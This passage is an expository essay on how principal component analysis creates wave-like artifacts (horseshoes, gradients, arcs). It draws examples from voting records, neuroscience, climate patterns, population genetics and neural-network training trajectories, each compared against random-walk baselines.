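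Other kernels give different formulas but similar shapes. Diaconis and colleagues suggest that horseshoes are so common because matrices of this kind are "totally positive". They write that, by standard theory, one component of such a matrix increases along the ordering and the next rises and falls once. Their own sine turns down slightly at the ends, so it fits this description only approximately.

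They compared 401 members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 669 roll calls in 2005 and found two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain the horseshoes, they placed members on a line from left to right and gave each bill a cut-point, with members on one side voting yes and those on the other voting no. This is the model of the four towns, with bills in place of days and a cut-point in place of the edge of the warm air. They then gave each party its own line, with only a fixed background similarity between members of different parties.

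In this model, PC1 separates the parties, PC2 orders the members of one party and PC3 orders the members of the other. The real votes followed this pattern, with a first eigenvalue of 0.132 and the next two at 0.008 and 0.006. Applying PCA directly to the voting table gave a similar result.

The order of members along the curves mostly agreed with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave them on 20 selected votes. But the scaling separated some members whom the group rated equally. For example, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, each took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same vote. The scaling ranked them 248th and 373rd.

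A horseshoe's bend appears in a model where members differ only in left-right position, so it does not reveal a second political dimension on which moderates oppose extremists. Ecologists have long treated the bend as an artifact, and several of their standard methods "detrend" the axes to remove it.

Plotting later components against each other gives more elaborate Lissajous curves. For pure cosine waves on a line, the plot of PC2 against PC3 crosses itself once, where the points one sixth and five sixths of the way along the line land on the same spot, though they are far apart on the line and dissimilar in the data. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* mentions Lissajous curves from snapshots of a neural network taken during training, a pattern that random walks also produce.

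### Shifted copies of one signal

Waves can also appear when every feature records the same event at a slightly different time. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues found this in recordings from 832 monkey neurons (*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, 2016). The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. Several components reflected the monkey's decision. The second and third of these closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one (its slope and how fast that slope changed).

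Kobak and colleagues thought the two extra components were probably artifacts. They had pooled neurons from many recording sessions, and a response that the animal times for itself starts a little earlier in some sessions than in others. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there, gives

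aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

A bell that arrives slightly early is higher than an unshifted one on the rising side and lower on the falling side, so the difference between them has the shape of the slope z′(t). The population therefore contains two patterns, z and z′, although the neurons carry only one signal. If early and late shifts balance out, PCA returns the two patterns as separate components. The terms left out of the approximation add higher derivatives. Each derivative of a bell crosses zero once more than the one before, so the result looks like a series of waves of increasing frequency.

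The extra components are small when the shifts are small. Under this approximation, the slope component for a Gaussian bell has 2 per cent of the main component's variance when the standard deviation of the shifts is a fifth of the bell's, and about 12 per cent when it is half. Components this small hardly matter for summarizing the data, but they do matter for counting the signals. Williams raises this problem in *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data* for retinal and primate recordings, where small shifts from trial to trial add "illusory dimensions".

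Large shifts produce the same kind of covariance matrix as data on a ring. The blogger Konstantin (2012) made a random signal of 250 values and created 1,000 copies, each rotated by a random amount so that values leaving one end came back at the other. When every rotation is equally likely, the covariance of two positions depends only on their distance around the ring. The covariance matrix is therefore circulant, and its principal components are sine waves. The eigenvalue of each wave is proportional to its power in the original signal.

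The strongest wave in the signal comes first, and it need not be the slowest. If the signal contains more of a four-cycle wave than of any other, the four-cycle components come first, so a series of waves starting at an unexpected frequency can still be an artifact. The components also don't show the original signal's shape. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) demonstrates this with 100 signals, each made of six scaled copies of one pulse at different positions. Ordinary PCA returned complicated curves that did not resemble the pulse. A modified method, which treats a pattern and its shifted copies as a single component, recovered the pulse.

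Shinn's paper covers both smoothness and shifts, two causes that analysts can sometimes tell apart by realigning the signals. If the extra components come from shifts, they should shrink when the events line up. In experiments where rats set their own pace, Kobak and colleagues stretched each trial so that five events, such as the arrival of the reward, fell at the same times in every trial. To check that the stretching had not created patterns of its own, they also cut out short intervals around the events, analysed those instead, and found similar components.

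### When the waves do not appear

If the items form strong clusters with little similarity between them, the first components separate the clusters, and waves within each cluster appear in later components. This happens with the two parties in Congress and with the simulated survey that has no samples from the middle of its habitat. The split in Congress is real, but the one in the survey comes from the choice of where to sample.

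Noise affects the high-frequency waves first. In theory, independent noise of equal strength at every item adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the waves unchanged. But in a finite table the noise doesn't average out perfectly, so it mixes components with close eigenvalues. On the ring of twelve, the eigenvalues of frequencies 1 and 2 differ by 1.0, while those of frequencies 5 and 6 differ by only 0.03. In Novembre and Stephens's simulated line of demes, 12 of a possible 49 components were statistically significant.

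Enough noise removes even the first component. *Raman signatures of ferroic domain walls captured by principal component analysis* (2018) tested this on simulated Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters laser light. Twenty of them had a slightly shifted peak. Centring had already removed the average peak, so the first component was the peak's derivative, which showed which spectra had shifted. When the peak was 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the component was clear. At 100 times it was too noisy to measure the shift, and at 10 times it had disappeared.

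Having few features causes a similar problem, because the similarities are estimated from the features. With 62 genetic markers, as in the study of greenish warblers, the random error in a correlation near zero is about 0.13. On the ring of twelve, points four steps apart have a similarity of 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 62 features. The slow waves still appear because they depend on many pairs of points at once.

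The waves also change when similarity depends on where the items lie as well as on the distance between them. If one region varies more than the rest, or its places resemble one another over longer distances, it accounts for more of the variance, and the leading components concentrate there instead of spreading evenly. Temperature has this problem because its correlations extend further at high latitudes than near the equator.

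Similarity can also change over time. Shields and colleagues took three runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100 and computed air-pressure patterns for sixteen overlapping 100-year periods. The leading pattern, the North Atlantic Oscillation, was fairly stable. Depending on the run, 88 to 100 per cent of the comparisons between periods gave a correlation above 0.8, compared with 30 to 44 per cent for the third pattern, centred on Scandinavia. A single PCA of all 250 years would have given one fixed pattern and hidden the movement.

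### The same argument in climatology

Climatologists call the spatial patterns from PCA empirical orthogonal functions, and were debating how to interpret them well before the dispute over genetic maps. Novembre and Stephens cite several critical works from the 1980s and 1990s, including an exchange about how the shape of the region affects the patterns. The shape should matter because, as on the line and the grid, the waves have to fit between the edges, so moving the edges moves the highs and lows.

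The debate continues. Huth (2019), in *How to recognize a real teleconnection from a ghost pattern*, argues that several patterns still in use, including the Arctic Oscillation and the summer East Atlantic pattern, "do not correspond to real structures" in the atmosphere. A teleconnection is a link between the weather in distant places, such as a tendency for pressure to be high in one when it is low in the other. A "ghost pattern" is a component that looks like a teleconnection between places that have no such link.

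Huth created artificial data with a known structure to study two checks. The first is a one-point correlation map, which shows how strongly every other place is correlated with one chosen place. The ring of twelve points shows how such a map can reveal an artifact. The first pair of waves gives opposite points scores of opposite sign, as if one were high whenever the other was low. But their similarity before centring is 0.016, so a one-point map would show almost no relationship between them. The uncentred figure is the relevant one for climatologists because they usually subtract each place's average over time, not the average over places.

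The second check is to repeat the PCA on part of the region or part of the period. If two places really vary in opposite directions, that pattern should stay where it is as long as both remain in the sample, whereas a wave whose position depends on the sample's edges should move when those edges change.

Huth concludes that climatologists need rotated PCA to detect real teleconnections. Rotation replaces the leading components with combinations of them, chosen so that each pattern is concentrated in a few places. Without rotation, every pattern must be at right angles to the others, which forces a second wave to appear once there is a first. Rotation removes this requirement. Shields and colleagues agree that rotation can produce more localised and interpretable patterns, but point out that the choice of rotation is subjective and that the patterns still depend on the boundaries of the region.

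## What can a map-like genetic plot still tell us?

Novembre kept using PCA after showing with Stephens that local migration alone produces gradients. Later in 2008, Novembre, Johnson and colleagues applied it to the DNA of 1,387 people at 197,146 positions in the genome in *Genes mirror geography within Europe*. They started with 3,192 people but left out anyone whose grandparents came from different places, removed extreme genetic outliers and evened out the national samples. The plot of PC1 against PC2 looked like a map of Europe, with recognisable Iberian and Italian peninsulas. Even French-, German- and Italian-speaking Swiss tended to fall in different places.

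The researchers then tested whether the plot could predict where someone came from. They fitted latitude and longitude as quadratic functions of the two PC scores, leaving out one person at a time and predicting that person's origin from the rest. For populations with more than six people, half the predictions fell within 310 kilometres of the reported origin and 90 per cent within 700. Including the small populations raised these distances to 540 and 840 kilometres. Each function has only six coefficients, too few to fit the locations of three dozen populations separately.

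PC1 and PC2 account for only 0.30 and 0.15 per cent of the variance, because most genetic differences between Europeans are unrelated to where they live. But 1,387 people can have up to 1,386 components, and splitting the variance equally among them would give each 0.07 per cent. PC1 has about four times that share and PC2 about twice. Even a weak geographic pattern can stand out when the data cover so many positions in the genome.

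Novembre and colleagues explained the layout by genetic similarity that fades with distance, and also measured that decline directly. The plot had none of the clusters that a few sharply separate populations would have produced. PC1 ran from north-north-west to south-south-east, but the researchers warned that its direction and strength depend partly on where the samples come from. Haplotypes, which are combinations of variants inherited together, become less diverse from south to north, and the researchers cited this as better evidence that PC1's direction mattered in European history.

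The components are also still useful for studying the genetics of disease. If both a gene variant and a disease are more common in northern Europe, the two will be correlated even if the variant is harmless. Including the PC scores in the analysis can remove such false associations, and did so in the team's simulations. The traits in those simulations varied linearly with latitude or longitude, which the components predict well.

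### How closely genes match geography

In *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography*, Wang, Zöllner and Rosenberg (2012) used Procrustes analysis to measure how closely PC plots resemble maps. The method shifts, rotates, rescales and, if necessary, flips the PC plot to bring people as close as possible to their geographic positions. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the squared score is the share of the geographic scatter that the fitted plot accounts for. The researchers used the same 32,991 genetic markers in every comparison.

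| Region | Populations | People | Variance in PC1 and PC2 | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 44 | 749 | 6.3% | 0.849 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 23 | 348 | 2.0% | 0.790 |
| Europe | 37 | 1,378 | 0.5% | 0.780 |
| Central and South Asia | 18 | 362 | 2.9% | 0.737 |
| Worldwide | 53 | 938 | 10.9% | 0.705 |
| East Asia | 23 | 334 | 2.6% | 0.640 |

They shuffled the population labels 100,000 times for each region to see how often chance would do as well. In East Asia, 38 shuffles matched or beat the real score, and in the other regions none did. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for these maps. But shuffling also destroys any tendency of neighbours to be alike, so we cannot use the test to learn why neighbours are alike.

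The highest score came from Asia, which surprised the researchers because the Himalayas are a strong barrier to migration. PC1 largely separates the populations on either side of the mountains. Because these populations also lie west and east of each other, a sharp break between them can fit the map as well as gradual change does, so a high score is not evidence of gradual change.

The African score of 0.790 leaves out four hunter-gatherer populations and the Mbororo Fulani, who are nomadic herders. Including them lowers it to 0.548. These groups differ from their neighbours by more than distance would predict, and we learn more about their history from that difference than we would have from a good fit. Similarly, the Xibo live in north-western China but group genetically with people from the north-east, and historical documents record that they moved from there in 1764. Using their old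 home instead of their present one raises the East Asian score from 0.640 to 0.654.

### Different histories with the same plot

In *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, McVean (2009) worked out which features of a population's history determine its PC plot. If we trace two copies of the same piece of DNA back through their ancestors, the two lines eventually meet at a common ancestor. The number of generations back to that ancestor is the coalescence time. The two copies share the mutations that arose between the common ancestor of the whole sample and their own most recent one, so a shorter coalescence time means more shared mutations.

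After centring, the expected similarity of copies i and j, per variable position in the genome, is

K(i, j) = (t̄ᵢ + t̄ⱼ − t̄ − tᵢⱼ) / T

Here tᵢⱼ is the average coalescence time of i and j, t̄ᵢ is the average of i's times with everyone in the sample, and t̄ is the average over all pairs. T is the expected total branch length of the sample's family tree and affects only the scale of the plot. Two histories with the same average coalescence times therefore have the same expected plot, apart from scale.

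Suppose a population with 1,000 copies of each gene split 500 generations ago into two villages with 1,000 copies each, and the villages have had no contact since. The average coalescence time is 1,000 generations for two copies from the same village and 1,500 for two from different villages. Now suppose instead that two villages with 500 copies each have always existed, and that in every generation one copy in a thousand comes from the other village. The averages are the same, so PCA cannot distinguish complete isolation from permanent contact.

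The DNA still contains evidence that could distinguish a complete split from steady migration. After a complete split, nobody shares an ancestor from the past 500 generations with anyone in the other village, whereas with steady migration some people do. PCA loses this difference because it depends only on the average time back to a shared ancestor.

The formula also helps explain why uneven sampling distorts a plot, since the averages t̄ᵢ and t̄ depend on who is in the sample. With 80 people from one population and 20 from another, the larger group lies four times closer to the centre of the plot than the smaller one. McVean examined nine populations on a three-by-three grid with equal migration between neighbours. Equal samples reproduced the grid on the plot, but unequal samples distorted it. He concluded that the only way to avoid this was to take more equal numbers from each population.

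The European map still matched geography when Wang and colleagues reduced the larger samples to 50 people each, and the similarity score fell only from 0.780 to 0.777. *Genetic Structure of Europeans* (2009), a study of 3,112 people, used at most 100 from each group and also found a close match with geography. But its plot was a triangle with Finland, Italy and the eastern Baltic region at the corners, so the outline of the map depends on who is sampled.

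McVean could recover a specific historical quantity in the case of mixed ancestry. If someone has ancestors from two known populations, their position between the two on PC1 gives the share from each. He estimated this way that 20 African Americans typically had 70 to 90 per cent African ancestry. This interpretation requires independent knowledge of the mixing, because a third population that branched off from one of the two can also fall between them without any mixing.

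### An expansion at right angles to its gradient

In *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture* (2010), François, Currat and colleagues simulated the expansions mentioned earlier. They divided Europe into 2,688 cells, filled it with hunter-gatherers, and had farmers spread north-west from Anatolia, starting 400 generations before the present. In 19 of 20 runs without interbreeding, PC1 was a gradient from south-west to north-east, at right angles to the farmers' route. When the farmers started in Spain instead, the gradient was at right angles to the new route in all ten runs.

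The researchers attribute this pattern to a process called allele surfing. Only a few people settle each new area at the front of an expansion, so a rare gene variant can become common there by chance. Their descendants carry the variant into the next area. Over many generations, the variant dominates a wedge of territory stretching back from the front, while other variants dominate the wedges on either side. People along the route then share many founders, but people at the same distance from the start may not. The largest genetic differences therefore run across the route.

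Several results fit this explanation. On a plain grid, genetic distance grew faster across the expansion than along it. In a simulation with 10,581 variable positions, the 108 with common variants were enough to reproduce the PC1 map. Surfing is likely to have made these variants common.

Interbreeding did not usually change the result. When hunter-gatherers contributed 20 or 80 per cent of the final ancestry, the gradient still ran across the farmers' route in 31 of 40 runs. When they contributed more than 90 per cent, their earlier expansion mattered more. If that expansion came from the south-west, PC1 ran from south-east to north-west in all ten runs. Menozzi and colleagues found this same gradient and attributed it to farmers, but in these runs farmers contributed less than a tenth of the ancestry.

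Other measurements could still recover the route. In runs with less than 80 per cent hunter-gatherer ancestry, genetic diversity varied along the farmers' path even though PC1 ran across it. The share of farmer ancestry also changed along the path.

PC1 is not always at right angles to the route of an expansion, either. On a plain grid, with a recent expansion, small local populations and little migration, PC1 followed the route about half the time. François and colleagues also did not expect the right angle in long, narrow habitats, which leave little room for wedges to form side by side. They noted that four sets of studies of real Europeans had found four different directions for PC1, and declined to infer a history from any of them. Novembre and Stephens likewise wanted to combine genetic patterns with other kinds of data. In a letter reposted by the blog paleorecherche (2012), they credited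 Cavalli-Sforza with championing that approach.

### Elhaik's case against PCA

The strongest criticism of PCA in genetics is Elhaik's 2022 paper, *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*. Elhaik tested twelve common uses of the method and concluded that it was unsuitable for population genetics and that between 32,000 and 216,000 studies needed re-evaluation. The last column of the table below gives the main source of each problem.

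| Test case | Result | Main source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing four colours to two dimensions | Plotted distances differ from true ones | Dropping a component |
| Unequal sample sizes | The layout changes with the sizes | PCA and the choice of sample |
| Mixed populations (four cases) | Being between two groups does not establish mixture | Interpretation |
| Comparing pairs of populations | Clusters and distances are unreliable | Choice of sample and components |
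| Matching patients and controls | Correcting with PC scores can make results worse | Differences the components miss |
| Projecting new people onto an old plot | They can land on the wrong group | Missing reference groups |
| Ancient DNA | The same ancient people cluster with different modern ones | Choice of reference groups |
| Choice of genetic markers | Some markers separate populations better | Choice of data |
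| One person's ancestry | Eurasians can resemble people with Native American ancestry | Choice of reference groups |

Elhaik used colours as artificial populations because their true relationships are known. Each colour has three "genes", the amounts of red, green and blue, so Red is (1, 0, 0) and Black is (0, 0, 0). With equal samples of Red, Green, Blue and Black, the first two components account for 88 per cent of the variance. In a plot of those two components, each primary colour is 0.82 from Black, although the true distance is 1.

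As with the four towns, the flat plot leaves out a component, here brightness, which is what separates Black from the other three colours. In *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, the GitHub user dshriner reworked the colour model to separate two steps, changing the axes and then dropping some of them. Elhaik objects to the conclusions that researchers draw from the flat plot, not to the calculation.

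The problem with sample sizes is a property of PCA itself. In one of Elhaik's examples, there are 200 samples of Black, ten each of Red and Green, and five of Blue. Five samples add little variance, so the difference between Blue and Black falls almost entirely in the third component. On a plot of the first two components, Blue is about 0.07 from Black and Red is about 1.0 from it, though both are equally far from Black in the full data. In Elhaik's parable, researchers take a plot like this as evidence that Black is descended from Blue.

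The same thing can happen with people. Elhaik analysed the same samples of Chinese, Japanese and Italians each time, but varied the number of Mexican Americans included with them. With five Mexican Americans, all the Chinese and Japanese clusters contained only one of the two populations. That share fell to 93 per cent with 25 Mexican Americans and 40 per cent with 50.

Many of his other examples come from choosing samples to get a particular result. For instance, he could make Ashkenazi Jews overlap with Finns by including 400 Ashkenazi Jews and only 30 Europeans. This is good evidence that a dishonest or careless researcher could do the same, but it doesn't show how often ordinary samples mislead. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Technology Networks' *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified*, raised a similar concern about researchers who run PCA several times and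 are tempted to choose the output with the best story.

Plots can also be unstable when the samples weren't chosen to mislead. When Elhaik repeatedly left out one of 16 worldwide populations, with only ten people from each, Puerto Ricans moved from near the Europeans to between Europeans and Africans. The European map changed much less when Wang and colleagues left out one population at a time, with similarity scores between 0.764 and 0.810.

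Some of the criticisms go too far. Elhaik argues that when two components explain about 1 per cent of the variance, they capture no more population structure than components from randomised data would. The European components explain less than that, yet none of the 100,000 shuffled maps matched geography as closely. He also points out that the European method assigned only 24 per cent of people to the right country. That is a fair objection to using the method to identify nationality, but where neighbouring populations overlap, a prediction can be close to someone's home and still be in the wrong country.

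The conflicting results on disease studies are easier to reconcile. Elhaik put 20 Puerto Ricans among 300 Europeans and found that correcting with PC scores produced more false associations. On his plots, the Puerto Ricans could not be told apart from the Europeans, and a correction based on PC scores cannot remove a difference that those scores do not capture. Novembre and colleagues simulated traits that followed geography, which their scores captured well.

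Geneticists still use PCA. The 2025 paper *A probabilistic approach to visualize the effect of missing data on PCA* describes it as the most widely used method for reducing genetic data to a few dimensions.

### Taking the waves out

Frichot and colleagues tried to remove the effect of distance from the analysis itself. Standard factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, explains a table with a few factors and treats everything left over as independent noise. Their version, spatial factor analysis, expects the leftovers to be similar in nearby people. The model is

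G = UV + ε, where the covariance of ε for people i and j is exp(−d²/θ)

G is the table of genetic data, U contains each person's factor scores, V contains the weight of each gene variant, and d is the distance between two people. The parameter θ sets how far the expected similarity extends. The method first transforms the data so that the residuals would be uncorrelated if the model were right. It then finds the factors and transforms them back.

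The researchers tested this on a simulated line of local populations like the one used by Novembre and Stephens. When θ was 0.1 times the average distance between sites, the first two factors were still waves but the third was flat. At 0.2 times, only the first factor was still a wave, and at 0.3 times, all three were flat.

They then put a barrier in the middle of the line and let the two halves drift apart. PCA gave a horseshoe with a break at the barrier, while spatial factor analysis gave two distinct clusters. Results were similar for 418 people from 27 Asian populations, where PCA showed a continuous horseshoe and spatial factor analysis separated Central Asia from East Asia, with the Uyghur and Hazara in between.

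The gap in Asia may be real, but it looks clearer partly because of how Frichot and colleagues chose θ. They used a statistic that measures how well the results separate groups defined in advance. In the simulation they knew where the barrier was, but in real data, choosing the setting that best separates two groups makes the gap between them look cleaner than it would at other settings.

A smooth signal is also harder to detect after the correction. On the ring of twelve points in the previous section, the slowest wave had an eigenvalue of 1.98 and the fastest 0.33. A correction that fully removed this pattern would divide a signal's variance by the eigenvalue of the wave it matches, so a signal shaped like the slowest wave would need six times the variance of one shaped like the fastest to rank equally. The method therefore suits a search for barriers, but it could erase the gradient left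 by an expansion along with the one from local migration.

Changing θ cannot separate two causes that produce the same smooth pattern. If a genetic plot looks like a map, we can infer that genetic similarity falls with geographic distance, and we can often estimate where someone's grandparents lived. To tell whether the similarity comes from steady local migration, an expansion or an old split, we need other evidence, such as genetic diversity along a suspected route or DNA from people who lived at the time.

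## Which curves over time, depth or training would a random walk also draw?

Unlike villages, which have known positions, the states of a process have only an order. Examples of such states are a neural network's parameters after each step of training, or the activation for one word after each layer. If each state is the previous one plus a change, neighbouring states are alike, and PCA returns waves along the sequence. The simplest process of this kind is a random walk, where every change is random and unrelated to earlier ones. If a random walk would also produce a curve, that curve is weak evidence that the process was moving toward a particular state.

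### A walk of a thousand steps

Suppose a point takes 1,000 random steps, each of length 1, through a space with 10,000 dimensions. In so many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between any two of the point's positions is roughly the number of steps between them.

The four towns on the road have exactly these distances, so they have the same PC scores as a random walk with four states. For a walk with n states, the score of state i on component k is proportional to cos(πk(i − ½)/n), the same cosine as before.

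To find the variances, it helps to look at the operation that undoes K, the centred similarity matrix. For a random walk, this operation doubles each state's value and subtracts the values of its two neighbours. (An end state has only one neighbour, and its own value counts once.) On a wave that advances by an angle θ per step, the two neighbours add up to 2 cos θ times the state's own value, so the operation multiplies the wave by 2 − 2 cos θ. K must do the reverse. With θ = πk/n, this gives

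λ = 1 / (2 − 2 cos(πk/n)) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The exact formula gives the towns' eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29. The approximation holds for slow waves on a long walk. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | ½ | 61% |
| PC2 | 1 | 15% |
| PC3 | 1½ | 7% |
| PC4 | 2 | 4% |

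*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives these shares and finds an excellent match in a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Twelve components hold 95 per cent of the variance, even though every step went in a new direction. The plot of PC1 against PC2 is a parabola that bends halfway through the walk. Someone who didn't know the data came from a random walk might describe the plot as steady progress in one respect and a temporary reversal in another.

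The steps can follow any probability distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more directions than there are steps. In walks with fewer dimensions, PC1 still holds about 61 per cent of the variance on average, but that share varies more from walk to walk. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) reports these simulations. Moore and Ahmed had derived the same shares a year earlier while studying influenza.

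A low-dimensional map can predict left-out measurements well without establishing that the process behind them is low-dimensional. Moore and Ahmed examined this problem for the H3N2 flu strain, which has been mutating since it began to circulate in people in 1968. Other researchers had measured how well antibodies against one variant block another, and had summarised the results on a two-dimensional map. Adding dimensions did not improve its predictions of left-out measurements, but this doesn't establish that the virus evolves in only a few directions. Moore and Ahmed generated artificial measurements from a random walk in 100 dimensions and fitted maps to 90 per cent of them. Two dimensions predicted the remaining 10 per cent as well as 20 did.

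Moore and Ahmed used two other checks. In a high-dimensional random walk, squared distance grows linearly with the number of steps, and the influenza data came so close to this that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced them. The second check runs PCA on the first half of a sequence, then measures how much short pieces of the second half vary along the same directions. In a simulated walk in 100 dimensions, this largely removed PC1's dominance. When they made the steps ten times as large in 14 of the dimensions, the check identified those 14.

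### Parameters during training

Each training step uses a small batch of examples to estimate how to reduce the network's errors, then changes the parameters slightly, so each state is the previous one plus a small change. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* recounts that Lorch proposed in 2016 to visualise training by running PCA on snapshots of the parameters, and found oscillations that were hard to explain.

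Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein looked for the same curves in ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They recorded the parameters at 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and projected them onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible. The curves from the middle of training were almost identical to those of a random walk, though the resemblance weakened later. The share of variance explained by each component also matched, except that PC1 explained more than expected.

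A steady drift would explain the extra variance on PC1. If every step includes the same small push, PC1 aligns with that push, and the later components still behave like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein concluded from the extra variance that the network moved in a consistent direction over long periods. They could recognise the variance as extra only because they knew what a random walk would give. The parabola itself is no evidence for or against learning, although the network clearly did learn while its parameters traced these curves, since it ended up classifying 71 per cent of unseen images correctly.

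They also trained a simple linear classifier on small images. By the middle of training, its later components were mostly noise. This fits a random walk with a pull towards a centre, known as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Here ξₜ is the random step and α is the strength of the pull. The point first moves away from the centre like an ordinary random walk. If α is small, the pull balances the random steps after roughly 1/(2α) of them, and the point then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to a random walk's. They began to differ visibly at α = 0.001 and were unrecognisable at α = 0.1.

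In a real network, the pull is stronger in some directions than in others. The parameters travel furthest in the directions where the pull is weakest, so PCA picks those out. Because the network's error rises most slowly along them, the most prominent movement in a plot of training may not be the one that improved the network most.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates the complexity of trained networks by moving their parameters randomly near their final values and measuring how much the error increases. If PCA showed these movements as a smooth arc, that would not by itself mean that the sampling procedure was drifting in a preferred direction and giving unreliable estimates, because an unbiased procedure would produce the same arc until the pull keeping the parameters near those values took over.

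### When a turning point means something

Carroll and colleagues also applied PCA to their networks' predictions at different times in training. Each input was a sequence of 16 pairs of x and y, linked by a hidden set of weights plus noise, and the network had to predict each y from the earlier pairs. They trained 24 small transformers on data that contained different numbers of weight sets, from one to unlimited. A network could memorise the sets or approximate ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the pairs and also works for new sets.

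The researchers recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at 2,203 checkpoints during training and ran PCA on all the networks together. The first two components explained 27.5 per cent of the variance. Independent random walks from a common starting point would have given about 7 per cent with evenly spaced checkpoints, so the networks did share some directions of change. For networks with 16 to 128 sets of weights, the path on the plot bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

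A random walk's path also turns, and Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points are "not necessarily caused by meaningful signals in the data". They trusted their own turning points because the networks' errors on new sets of weights, measured without PCA, followed the same course, first falling and then rising. The errors were lowest at step 2,570 for 16 sets of weights, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128, out of 150,000 steps, and PC2 turned at matching points. If the turns had come only from a wave over training time shared by all the networks, the turns should have come at about the same step in every network.

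Two further results support this interpretation. The researchers measured each network's distance from memorisation and from ridge regression using all the predictions, without reducing them to two components. They also found that PC2 depended most on predictions early in a sequence, where the two methods differ most.

Even a turn that PCA would also draw for a random walk can coincide with a real stage of training. Suppose training has three equally long stages, A, B and C, separated by two rapid and unrelated changes of equal size. PC1 puts the stages in order, and PC2 separates B from the other two, so the path turns at B. This turn has the same cause as the four towns' arch, even though B is a real stage.

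The pace of change also affects when PC2 turns. If a random walk's steps are three times as long in its first half as in its second, PC2 turns a third of the way through instead of halfway. By then, 60 per cent of the final squared distance from the start has accumulated, so the turn is closer to the midpoint of the change than to the midpoint of the time. Carroll and colleagues accordingly interpret PC1 as "development time", which advances quickly only when the network changes quickly.

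However, the walk in this example has no stages or goal, so the timing of its turn shows that the pace changed, but not that the change served a purpose. The choice of checkpoints also affects the curves. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training, and got fairly different curves when they used only the evenly spaced ones. Taking more checkpoints from one period gives that period more weight, just as uneven sampling distorts a genetic map.

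### Activations from layer to layer

In a transformer with 32 layers, the activation for one word goes through 33 states, which are the initial embedding and the running total after each layer adds to it. Each state typically has thousands of coordinates, so there are far more dimensions than steps. If the additions were unrelated and equally large, PC1 would hold 61 per cent of the variance and change steadily with depth. PC2 would hold 15 per cent and peak or dip in the middle layers.

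Unrelated additions also produce such a plot, so the plot alone is not enough to show that one process builds up throughout the network while another is active in the middle layers and fades by the end. None of these additions cancels any other, because they are all at right angles. The position of the peak may also have a simple cause, such as differences in the additions' lengths. If they were three times as long in the second half of the network as in the first, PC2 would peak two thirds of the way through.

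One check is to run PCA, without centring, on what each layer adds instead of on the running total. For a pure random walk with equal steps, no component of the additions stands out. If several layers push the activation in the same direction, or later layers reverse what earlier ones added, the similarities between the additions show it. A claim about a process in the middle layers needs this kind of evidence, because a random walk would also produce the arc.

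### Activations from token to token

Activations at successive tokens are less like a random walk. In a recurrent network such as the one Elman studied, the state after each word depends directly on the state after the previous word, but in a transformer the activation at each token starts from that token's own embedding. Neighbouring activations in a transformer are still alike because the two tokens share nearly all of the preceding text, the layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and a passage usually stays on one topic for a while.

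The process with a pull towards a centre is therefore a better comparison. The variance of a slow wave is then approximately proportional to

1 / (α² + (1 − α)θ²)

where θ is again the angle by which the wave advances at each step. With α = 0, this gives the shares of a random walk. With α = 0.1, similarity halves about every seven tokens. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, PC1 would then hold only about 2 per cent of the variance, and PC2 almost exactly as much. Random variation would mix such closely matched waves, and no clean arc would appear.

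A clean arc over a long passage therefore requires something that changes slowly from beginning to end. This might be the subject of the text or the position of the tokens. Some transformers, including those of Carroll and colleagues, add a learned vector for each position to the input. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, these can produce waves whatever the text is about. A researcher can check for this by shuffling the words and seeing whether the arc remains.

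### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have had a long dispute over another curve in time, the rotation. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues analysed recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making 108 different reaching movements. They used a method called jPCA, which first reduces the activity to a few principal components, usually six, and then fits the equation

dX/dt = MX

X is the state of the activity, and the method restricts M to matrices that rotate X. The plot shows the plane with the strongest rotation. Michaels and colleagues limited the method to six components in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) to avoid finding spurious rotations.

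The activity rotated in the same direction for all the movements. Churchland and colleagues took this as evidence that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which each state of the whole population of neurons leads to the next. The rival view was that individual neurons represent features of a movement, such as its direction or force.

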